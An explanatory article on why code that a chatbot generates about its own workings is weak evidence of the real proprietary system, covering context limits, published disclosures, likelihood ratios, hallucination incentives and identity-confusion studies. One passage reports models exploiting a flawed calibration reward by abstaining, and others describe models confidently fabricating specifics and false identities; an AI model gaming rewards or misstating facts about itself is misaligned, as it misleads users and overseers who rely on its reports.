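# Why code generated by a language model is unreliable evidence of how a proprietary chatbot works

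## What a chatbot system consists of and how much of it the model can see

A proprietary chatbot is a conversational AI service, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose operator keeps the model and most of the software behind it private. People who want to understand one, or build something like it, often begin by asking the chatbot. A user types "write out the code that runs you" and gets back several hundred lines of Python, with a class for the neural network, a function that picks a model for each request, a safety filter, a cache, and comments explaining the choices. The code may run. How much it reveals about the company's actual system depends on what information the language model had when it wrote the code, and it had very little about most parts of the system.

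A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its architecture consists of the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the network learned in training and that determine its output. A chatbot also needs serving code, the software that runs the model for users. Two products can use the same network and still behave differently. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and reserves Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for organisations and individuals it has vetted.

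### One message's path through the system

When the user types the request into the company's app, the app sends it to the company's servers. Software there joins it to the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model itself keeps no record between requests. The model's context is all the text and other input it gets when it produces an answer. The context doesn't include the app's own code, and it may not even identify the kind of app. For example, the system prompt of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) refers to "this web-based, mobile, or desktop chat interface", which doesn't specify which of the three the user has open.

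Many services then choose which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions take over. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted three months later that GPT-5.1 kept the router in its automatic mode. This all happens before the chosen model receives anything, so the context contains no record of the choice unless someone adds one. Outsiders also have trouble detecting a router. An article in Fortune (2025) on the GPT-5 launch pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that GPT-4 had used one too.

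In its Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the user may have selected a Fable model and that a safeguard may have redirected the query to Opus 5. The passage does not indicate whether a particular query was redirected. Anthropic adds that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier replies may correctly name a different model.

The warning is in the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places in the context before the user's first message. The model has fuller access to this prompt than to any other part of the chatbot system, since it receives every word. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's name, the string that developers use to call it and the date at which its knowledge ends, all in plain sentences. It also contains a placeholder for the current date. Software on the server replaces the placeholder with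 the real date, so the model receives the date but not the program that supplied it.

The position of that placeholder is still some evidence about the servers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, observed that it comes a few lines from the end, which makes sense for caching. A server can store its computation for the unchanging opening of a prompt and reuse it, but a date at the top would force it to redo everything below whenever the date changed. A model could draw the same conclusion from the same text, but like Willison, it would be guessing about the serving code from a document.

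If the chatbot can search the web, read files or run programs, the context also holds descriptions of those tools and, after each use, the results. It does not hold the program that carries out the search. The public cannot see much of what the context holds. Willison has pointed out that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. He found an example in September 2026, when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The reply gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to blocks of instructions that follow the core prompt when particular features are on. The evidence for those blocks is partly the model's own output, though the model was describing text that would have been in its context.

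The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights and passes on the result. The network never receives the weights themselves as input, the way it receives a user's message, and it cannot open them as a file. No step counts the layers and passes on the total, either. A model can state its number of layers correctly if training left that fact in its weights or if the context contains it. Otherwise it has to guess or work the number out from its own internal activity, and it is not obvious how it could do that.

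This computation produces a set of probabilities for the next token, and the serving code uses them to pick one, a step called sampling. Operators can adjust how likely the code is to pick a less probable token. The chosen token is then added to the context, and the cycle repeats. The context doesn't include the sampling settings or the tokens that weren't chosen.

Safety filters are usually separate models, called classifiers, that read the conversation. According to Anthropic's system card, a classifier can either pass the conversation to a less capable model or end it with a hard block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes production classifiers outside the main model, along with a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. A filter that finds nothing wrong need not leave a trace, but the Opus 5 prompt names six reminders or warnings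 that Anthropic may send to the model when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The model then receives the reminder, but not the classifier or the threshold that triggered it. The reminder's origin is also uncertain, and the prompt advises caution because users can type text that claims to come from Anthropic.

The serving code groups requests from many users into batches for the hardware to process together, and caches work that it can reuse. Batching can change the last decimal places of the results and occasionally which token is chosen, but nothing labels the change as an effect of batching. The model could read the serving code only if someone pasted it into the context or provided a tool that could open the files.

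### Four places a self-description can come from

A self-description is anything, including code, that a model writes about its own identity, design or workings. Any accurate information in it has four possible sources: text about AI systems in the training data, facts the company taught the model about itself, the context, and introspection.

Training data contains a great deal about how language models work, including research papers, tutorials, open-source serving software and speculation about rival products. *Another Blueprint in the Wall* (Khadangi, 2026) shows how detailed a design a model could produce from such material. Khadangi held ten sessions with each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, asking what architecture each would prefer to have and then pressing for the full design. The models had no access to their serving code or layer maps, but they still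 produced equations, exact dimensions and wiring diagrams. In all twenty sessions with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the proposed design took in raw bytes or groups of bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, an idea researchers had already published as the Byte Latent Transformer. Khadangi considers the public literature a plausible source but does not rule out others, such as preferences instilled by post-training. Because the question was about a future design, the byte-level input is also poor evidence about the present one.

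Training text is also older than the model trained on it. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company collected the model's training data no later than 6 August 2026. It released the model on 3 September. Public writing from before August describes earlier systems. OpenAI also lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, so an older model's description of itself could in principle end up in a newer model's training data. A company could also train a model on its private code. Outsiders cannot rule that out, which is one reason an accurate detail in a chatbot's answer is not strictly impossible.

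A company can teach a model facts about itself directly in post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text prediction and turns the model into an assistant with a name and manner. Suppose a developer calls Claude Fable 5.1 through its API, where the prompts of Anthropic's consumer apps don't apply, and writes no system prompt. If the model gives its exact version number, it most likely learned the number in post-training, because its knowledge ends in June 2026 and its system card is dated 1 September. But the company chooses which facts to teach. It has good reason to teach the model its name. If it keeps the layer count secret, it has little reason to teach that count to a model the public can question.

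The Opus 5 system prompt contains the clearest example of a model getting information from its context. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. The prompt describes these events and states that they came after the model's training data, so Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Without that paragraph, Claude would not know about them unless it found them through a search. Chatbots have sometimes recited their system prompts accurately, and they could do so because that text was also in their context.

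Files that a model reads with a tool are also part of its context. An open-weight model (one whose weights and architecture are public) running on someone's own computer can use a file-reading tool to look up its number of layers in its configuration file. It will probably get the number right, as would any other model given the same file. A coding agent for a closed model can likewise read the client program on the user's machine, but it cannot read the company's serving code there, because that code is on other computers.

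Introspection, finally, means reporting on one's own internal states by way of those states, without inferring them from public knowledge. For example, a model might predict its own answer to an unfamiliar question better than a second model that has studied the first one's past behaviour. The network has at least a physical route for this, because it can draw on intermediate results from earlier tokens when it computes each new one. Researchers disagree about how much models use that route. Khadangi calls the research mixed, with some studies reporting limited self-prediction and others finding only a weak match between models' self-reports and experimenters' measurements. Whichever studies are right, introspection would not give a user the serving code, because it would reach only the network's own activity, and the router, the sampler and the batching software all run outside the network.

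One answer can mix several of these sources, and its wording doesn't show which part came from which. In the several hundred lines of Python, the model's name in the opening comment might come from post-training and the names of its tools from the context. Most of the rest is probably pieced together from other people's published code.

### What companies publish and what they withhold

Companies publish a fair number of documents about their closed systems. These documents can end up in later training data. They also provide ground truth, meaning independently known facts that anyone can use to check what a chatbot writes about itself.

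The longest of them are system cards, which report on a model's testing and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists shorter documents of the same kind, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Developer documentation gives practical facts such as model names and knowledge cutoffs. Willison found that the documentation for Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the end of both its training data and its reliable knowledge.

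System prompts are partly public. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its consumer apps, and Willison tracks the changes. But Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use unpublished versions. So if a chatbot recites a prompt that differs from the public one, that doesn't by itself prove that the chatbot made something up.

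Developers disclose almost nothing about the architecture of the most capable closed models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI on the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. The September card's table of contents has no section on architecture. OpenAI's card for Astra has three short paragraphs on data and training, which state that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, but give no sizes.

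Google decides product by product how much to publish about its models. It gives the sizes and design types of its open-weight Gemma 4 models, which include a 31-billion-parameter dense model and a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's specialised parts. Google has also described its closed Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers. That description rules out some designs but is far from detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the models.

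Companies disclose a little more about training data, at least in Europe. OpenAI's summary for Astra, which it wrote for the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. That is the highest range on the form and has no upper limit, so 11 trillion and 100 trillion would be reported the same way. The summary names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the most relevant crawled sites only by category, such as academic repositories and legal resources. Anthropic's system card refers to a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data.

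Serving code stays almost entirely private, though system cards sometimes describe what it does. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, the system switched conversations to Opus 4.8 after a block related to cybersecurity, and to Opus 5 after one related to biology or AI research. A reader could use the system card to check whether Python code generated by the chatbot includes this switch and names the right models. The reader couldn't use it to check the code's batch sizes, caching rules or sampling settings, because the card doesn't give them.

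## Why plausible code is weak evidence about the code that runs

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a user suspects that a chatbot's servers cache their work in a particular way, and the chatbot writes serving code that caches work in that way. The code supports the suspicion only to the extent that the chatbot would have been less likely to write it if the servers worked differently. If the chatbot would have been just as likely to write it either way, the code is not evidence about the servers, however plausible it is.

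### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

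In an invented example, a user thinks before asking that there is a 30% chance that the system has a feature, so the prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The model's answer includes the feature with probability 0.60 if the system has it and 0.55 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, if the answer includes the feature. This gives posterior odds of about 0.47, or a probability of about 32%, which is two percentage points higher than before. If the model included the feature only 5% of the time when it was absent, the ratio would be 12 and the same answer would raise the probability to about 84%. The model includes a real feature equally often in both versions, so the difference comes from how often it includes one that the system doesn't have.

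Users of a closed chatbot may notice that the code included something the company later confirmed, but they rarely see what the model would have written if the company had built something else. For common features such as batching, it would probably have written much the same code, because most of its material comes from public text, which doesn't depend on what the company built.

A model's self-description can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how the model works. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, argues that the same mechanism produces accurate self-description and confident confabulation. He quotes a passage that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated about the limits of language models. According to the passage, its claims are accurate, but the model generated them because of the conversation's technical, critical tone, not because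 they were accurate, and would have generated the opposite claims just as fluently under a different framing. The passage can't prove Miller's point, because it is also a self-description and his instructions had already told the model that it was a stateless text-processing function.

### Asking ten times

If a user asks ten times and gets the same feature each time, applying the 1.09 ratio ten times is valid only if the answers are independent of one another, given whether the feature exists. Ten answers from one model are not independent in this way, because they share the same weights and training text. If they were, the combined ratio would be about 2.4, which would raise the 30% prior to about 51%.

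Suppose, as an extreme case with the same numbers, that every model either always asserts the feature or never does. Then 60% of the models whose systems have the feature always assert it, as do 55% of those whose systems lack it. The first answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, which brings the probability to 32%. The user can then predict every later answer, so the probability stays at 32% however many more the user collects.

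Real models are less rigid than this, and repetition does measure a model's tendency to make the assertion. But that tendency may come from public text, regardless of how the real system works. So, as Khadangi points out about his own repeated sessions, a detail that recurs is stronger evidence of how the model behaves, but not of how the system is implemented. Asking a rival company's model helps less than it seems to, because the two models have probably learned from much of the same literature.

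Disagreement between answers is more useful. If ten answers give ten different layer counts, at least nine are wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Many programs fit the same description

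Even when public information is accurate, many different programs can fit it. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. For example, a programmer could satisfy OpenAI's short description of the GPT-5 router with a small trained classifier, a list of hand-written rules, or a language model that grades every message. A few dozen test messages might not be enough to tell these apart.

Ten design choices with three workable options each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible designs. If the public evidence ruled out 99% of them, about 590 would remain, and a model asked for the code would write one of those. It would probably pick a conventional design, which is reasonable if the company made conventional choices, but the evidence wouldn't rule out the others.

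Running the generated code rules out few of the designs the company might have used. A successful run shows that the parts work together and that such a design is possible. But a capable coding model can write a working program whether or not the design matches the company's, so a successful run is about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Reproducing the chatbot's observed behaviour would be stronger evidence because it would rule out designs that can't produce that behaviour, but it wouldn't help the user choose among the remaining designs.

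### The cost of detail

Detail makes generated code look like a company's own work, but each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a program contains twenty independent details about the real system, each with a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. On average fourteen would be right, but the user wouldn't know which ones. Each detail would need about a 96.6% chance of being right for the whole program to have even odds of being correct.

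This result depends on the assumption that the details are independent. If the twenty details were all right or all wrong together, the chance of a fully correct program would be 70%. Some details of a real system are related. The width of a layer, for instance, limits the sensible ways of dividing it up. But a model can learn such conventions from textbooks and apply them to an invented system, so details that fit together can still be false. The details would be right together if they all came from the same real file, and the memorisation objection below depends on whether that can happen.

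A vague claim, such as "the servers reuse computation for repeated openings", is more likely to be true than a specific one, such as "the servers keep that computation for 300 seconds in blocks of 16 tokens". Kalai and colleagues observe that when language models bluff, they tend to give specific answers, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been better. Code makes this worse because a program usually needs some value before it will run, even where a sentence could leave the number out.

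### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why models that lack a fact often produce a specific answer rather than leave a blank or write that they don't know. One reason comes from pretraining (the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text) and the other from how developers grade models afterwards.

The pretraining argument compares generating statements with sorting them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. Anyone could use a language model as a sorter, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors. In symbols:

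err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the rate at which it misclassifies items in the test set ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

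Birthdays don't follow patterns the way spelling does, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They didn't study questions about a model's own implementation, but a private cache setting resembles a birthday because it is a more or less arbitrary number, and it may never have been made public.

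Popular rumours are a separate problem. The paper builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents themselves, so a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the distribution the training text came from. By that definition, a model that repeats widely published but false speculation about a rival's architecture is not hallucinating.

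The second reason is how tests are graded. Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score for answering is therefore the probability that the answer is correct, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering becomes:

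q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. Under ordinary grading, a model with a 20% chance of naming the right layer count would score 0.2 points on average by guessing. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it would lose 0.6 points on average.

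Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at best. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which runs unit tests on a model's patches to real software. A patch that marks a missing value as unknown fails like any other broken patch. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's ratings, may add to the pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns that bias.

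This argument about incentives doesn't prove that any particular line of code is a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. When the penalty was the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

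The same experiment showed why developers might not adopt a fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered the share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same method raised that model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Training can make a model respond to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces an earlier failure to a common training method that divides each group of rewards by their spread. When a group contains only two different rewards, this division gives the model the same signal for a mild penalty as for a severe one. He and colleagues removed that step and adjusted the rewards to keep training stable. As the requested accuracy rose from 10%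 to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

That is real progress, but on SimpleQA the same model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with about 1 point across all the benchmarks pooled. He et al. note that errors on tests like SimpleQA more often come from missing facts than from faulty reasoning. A model describing its own system is also missing facts, because the server's settings are private.

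A model may also abstain for reasons other than ignorance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some rewards meant to improve confidence estimates give a model a higher reward for answering incorrectly. Models exploited this mostly by abstaining, which the experiment counted as a wrong answer. So a chatbot's refusal to give its layer count doesn't show whether the number is in its weights.

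### Memorised code

The best objection is that the model may have memorised real documentation or code. This surely happens with public documentation, and the output can then be accurate, but it adds nothing to what the user could read in the documentation directly. If a real private server file was in the training data, however, and the model learned it well enough to reproduce it, the twenty details would all be right and the output would be strong evidence.

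Even if the chatbot's code were in the training data, a model could not be relied on to reproduce it accurately. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places online. A neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does, and a private file that appeared only once would be even harder to reproduce.

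OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides a rare measurement of how well models predict a company's private code. It reports log-perplexity, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, on OpenAI's internal codebase. This fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual unit, the recent model gives the correct next token a probability of about 47% (as a geometric mean), up from 37% for GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that OpenAI tested the models on a fixed snapshot of code held out of training, so the figures measure prediction rather than recall.

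These numbers support the objection a little, because models are getting better at guessing what their developer's code looks like, and better guesses should mean higher likelihood ratios. But at 47% per token, the chance of producing an average stretch of 100 tokens exactly is about 1 in 10³³, even with the real preceding code in the context, which a chatbot user can't supply. A user doesn't always need an exact match, since differently worded code can do the same job, but a timeout or a batch size has to match exactly. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the held-out sample behind these numbers is small, and raises the concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort comparisons with the oldest models.

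A model that has memorised a real file tends to reproduce it in the same words in fresh conversations, down to arbitrary names and numbers, while invented text varies more. Even repeated text may not come from the chatbot's own code, because models also memorise popular open-source servers. To check for this, a tester could search public code for the distinctive parts and see whether other companies' models produce them too. The tester would then need to check an arbitrary detail against a source that wasn't available to the model, such as documentation the company published later.

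One good match of this kind could be stronger evidence than hundreds of repeated answers. Suppose a setting has 1,000 equally likely values, and a model that had memorised the file would give the correct value half the time. A model that was guessing would give it 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 500, so a single match would raise a 1% probability of memorisation to about 83%.

### Code that the model helped to write

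A newer objection is that AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, so perhaps Claude's guess about Anthropic's servers deserves more weight than an outsider's. The premise is largely right. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as putting Claude's share at "90%-plus". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result. Companies count these shares in different ways, and the figures don't measure how many design decisions AI makes. Still, OpenAI reports meaningful design contributions from AI in its most recent models, so the objection applies to architecture as well as serving code.

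Writing a file doesn't add it to a model's weights. When Claude works on Anthropic's code, the relevant files and instructions are in its context. A customer's conversation contains none of them, so unless Anthropic later trains a model on that work, Claude brings to the conversation only the habits it already had.

Those habits could still carry some information. If a model tends to solve a problem in a certain way and also wrote the company's solution, its guess will be right more often than another model's. This should work best for choices that depend on taste, such as how to organise a program, and worst for those that depend on private facts about hardware, traffic or cost. Researchers could measure the effect by taking public projects that a model largely wrote after its training data ended, asking the same model to guess their design from a short description, and comparing its score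 with those of other models. If habit raised the likelihood ratio in the earlier example from 1.09 to 2, the 30% prior would become 46%, which is a useful increase but still less than even odds.

### Code that has changed since training

Even a perfectly memorised file may be out of date. A model's weights stop changing when its training ends, but engineers can change the serving code at any time. OpenAI stopped collecting training data for GPT-6 Astra at least four weeks before releasing it, so the data couldn't have included any serving code that engineers wrote in those weeks. The data also gets older for as long as the model stays in use.

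AI coding tools probably make details about a server go out of date faster. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's share-offering filing, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That figure covers all of the company's code, much of which may be new features or experiments. If each detail of a server had a 5% chance of changing each month, a correct detail would have about a 74% chance of still being current after six months, and twenty independent details would have about a 0.2% chance of all being current.

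Architecture doesn't become outdated in the same way, because a finished model normally keeps its layers and their sizes. A layer count recalled correctly would stay correct for that model, but it might not apply to a later model the company offers under the same product name.

### Clues in the request

Sometimes the user supplies the useful information. A request might include an error message, response times or part of the client program, and a model can reason well from these. If repeated prompts come back faster, for example, the model can sensibly infer a prompt cache and include one in its code. The code is then informative in the way an engineer's analysis would be, and the user should judge it on the clues and the reasoning. A capable model from another company should reach a similar conclusion from the same clues.

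Generated code may also repeat an assumption in the user's request. If a user asks a chatbot to "show how your mixture-of-experts router works", the answer will probably include such a router whether or not the real model has one. The user can check this by asking again in a new conversation without the assumption, and then once more with an incompatible one. If the chatbot presents its code equally confidently each time, the feature came from the question.

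## What models answer when asked what they are and how they are built

A model's name should be the easiest fact about itself to get right, since developers have good reason to teach it. Researchers can also check the answer immediately. Most models usually give the right name, but the exceptions are common and odd enough to help show where such answers come from.

### Names

In August 2026 a researcher asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", with no system prompt. Each model answered eight questions in each of eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. The researcher reached 180 of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, and ran the other ten, all open-weight, separately.

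Some hosting companies add hidden prompts that tell a model what to call itself, which could have skewed the results. To detect them, the researcher sent hosts a one-token message such as "hi" and checked how many tokens each host counted. A total above ten suggested hidden text, since the formatting around a message takes up only a few tokens. The researcher excluded 58 of the 238 models on OpenRouter because none of their hosts passed this check.

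About 60% of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Each model gave 320 answers, so one that gave a wrong name 0.3% of the time, independently on each try, would have about a 62% chance of doing so at least once. Across all models and languages, about 8% of answers had a wrong name. Because the median was below 1%, nearly all of these came from the half of the models with the higher error rates.

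The scoring compared each answer with the name of the model's family, so a new Claude model that gave an older model's name still passed.

An earlier sweep in March 2026 covered 102 models with 32 questions in English and Chinese. Its text gives the number of models with at least one wrong name as 36 in one place and 38 in another. The second figure fits its count of 64 models that always gave the right name. Either way, the share was a little over a third, compared with 60% in August. The August sweep collected nearly six times as many answers from each model and used six more languages, so it had many more chances to catch an error, and the higher share isn't evidence that models got worse.

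The rate of wrong names varied widely with the language of the question. In August, it was lowest in English and highest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, where Claude models sometimes answered that they were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave no wrong names in Chinese but had high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Perhaps Alibaba taught those models their name mainly in Chinese and the training didn't carry over to other languages, though the sweep can't confirm that.

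Models also differed in how consistent their mistakes were. When three versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95–100% of the time, so they seem to have learned that particular name. The instruction-following versions of OLMo, an open-weight family, were similarly consistent in wrongly giving the name ChatGPT. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, but these were spread over more than a dozen identities, and no single one made up half of them. It seems not to have learned any name well.

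Leading questions can also change a model's answer, though some suggested names work better than others. The researcher asked each model whether it was one of several chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, leaving out its own family. The list included three invented names to measure how readily the model agreed to anything. More models accepted Qwen than any other name, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama.

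A model's answer could also depend on which company hosts it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names about equally often through Anthropic's service and Amazon's, but significantly more often through Google's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference between hosts. The cause is unknown, but it could be the serving software.

### Why a wrong name doesn't prove copying

The simplest explanation for a wrong name is that the model is continuing the text in the most likely way. Soon after ChatGPT's release, most examples on the web of an AI assistant introducing itself came from ChatGPT, so a new assistant with no other information about its identity tended to name ChatGPT or OpenAI. As other assistants spread, the most likely name began to depend on context. An AI writing in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek or Qwen than one writing in English is, which would explain Claude Opus 4.8's mistakes.

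Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, could produce the same mistakes. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant calls itself Claude may learn to use that name too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Those figures describe account activity, which is a different kind of evidence from the name a model gives.

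Kimi's answers fit the accusation. If the model had only absorbed names from the web, it should have named ChatGPT more often, so its consistent answer of "Claude" suggests heavy exposure to Claude's outputs. But the answers don't show whether Moonshot collected those outputs directly from Claude or used conversations that other people had gathered and published.

Models also give wrong names when distillation is an unlikely explanation. The software engineer Shrivu Shankar's *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 regularly identifies as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Shankar thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic set out to distil such an old model. Old ChatGPT conversations may still be in the training data, or Sonnet 5 may have learned the name from outputs of earlier Claude models. In the same tests, OpenAI's models never identified as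 another lab's model, though they briefly identified as a Tesla Model S. The August sweep found OpenAI models that did name another lab, including one that answered in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it.

The argument about copying goes back at least to 2024. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, gave a user an answer that appeared to name OpenAI as the model's developer. When the user asked for details of Spark's programming interface, the reply linked to OpenAI's site. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and blamed the answers on training data that both models shared.

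Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, investigated such cases across 27 models and found what they called identity confusion in seven (25.93%). Versions of the same model tended to produce similar outputs, but the confused models' outputs differed markedly from those of other models, so Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than reuse. The difference in outputs is good evidence against simple relabelling but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model that has learned from some of another's answers can still write quite differently overall.

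Their list of six types of confusion is still useful. A model can give the wrong name, the wrong creator or a false affiliation with a company. It can describe its purpose, design or version wrongly or too vaguely, or claim abilities it lacks. It can also supply another product's links and documentation, as Spark did. This last type is the most likely to mislead someone reading generated code, who may take OpenAI's web address or message format as a sign of a secret partnership, even though the format is a common convention. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), for example, used a single OpenAI-compatible interface to reach sixteen models from thirteen developers.

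Krishna and Jain tested how reliably models identify themselves under pressure. They hid questions about the model, its company and the company's country inside stories, hypothetical situations and pictures, and told the model to work out the answer. If it evaded the question, an AI agent followed up as many as three times, more directly each time. Another model then judged the whole conversation. Models plainly gave a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so most often. Its figure rises to 96% if hedged guesses and role play are also counted.

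These rates aren't comparable with the 8% from the August sweep, because the questions push a model to deduce an identity when it might otherwise have given its usual name. The plain failure rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain tentatively suggest that the developers strengthened the models' identity training. If so, a company can stop a model from giving the wrong name without removing whatever caused the error, and a model that gives the right name may still have learned from a competitor's model.

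### Version and ability

Knowing a model's family gives little information about how the system works, since one family can include models of very different sizes and dates. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. The models could offer several guesses, each with a probability. They identified their family but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). In an ordinary chat, the same models can usually get both right because the system prompt contains them.

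Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, the research group Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is Anthropic's most capable public line and Haiku its smallest. If solving hard problems in training had shaped how the models describe themselves, the two estimates should have been far apart.

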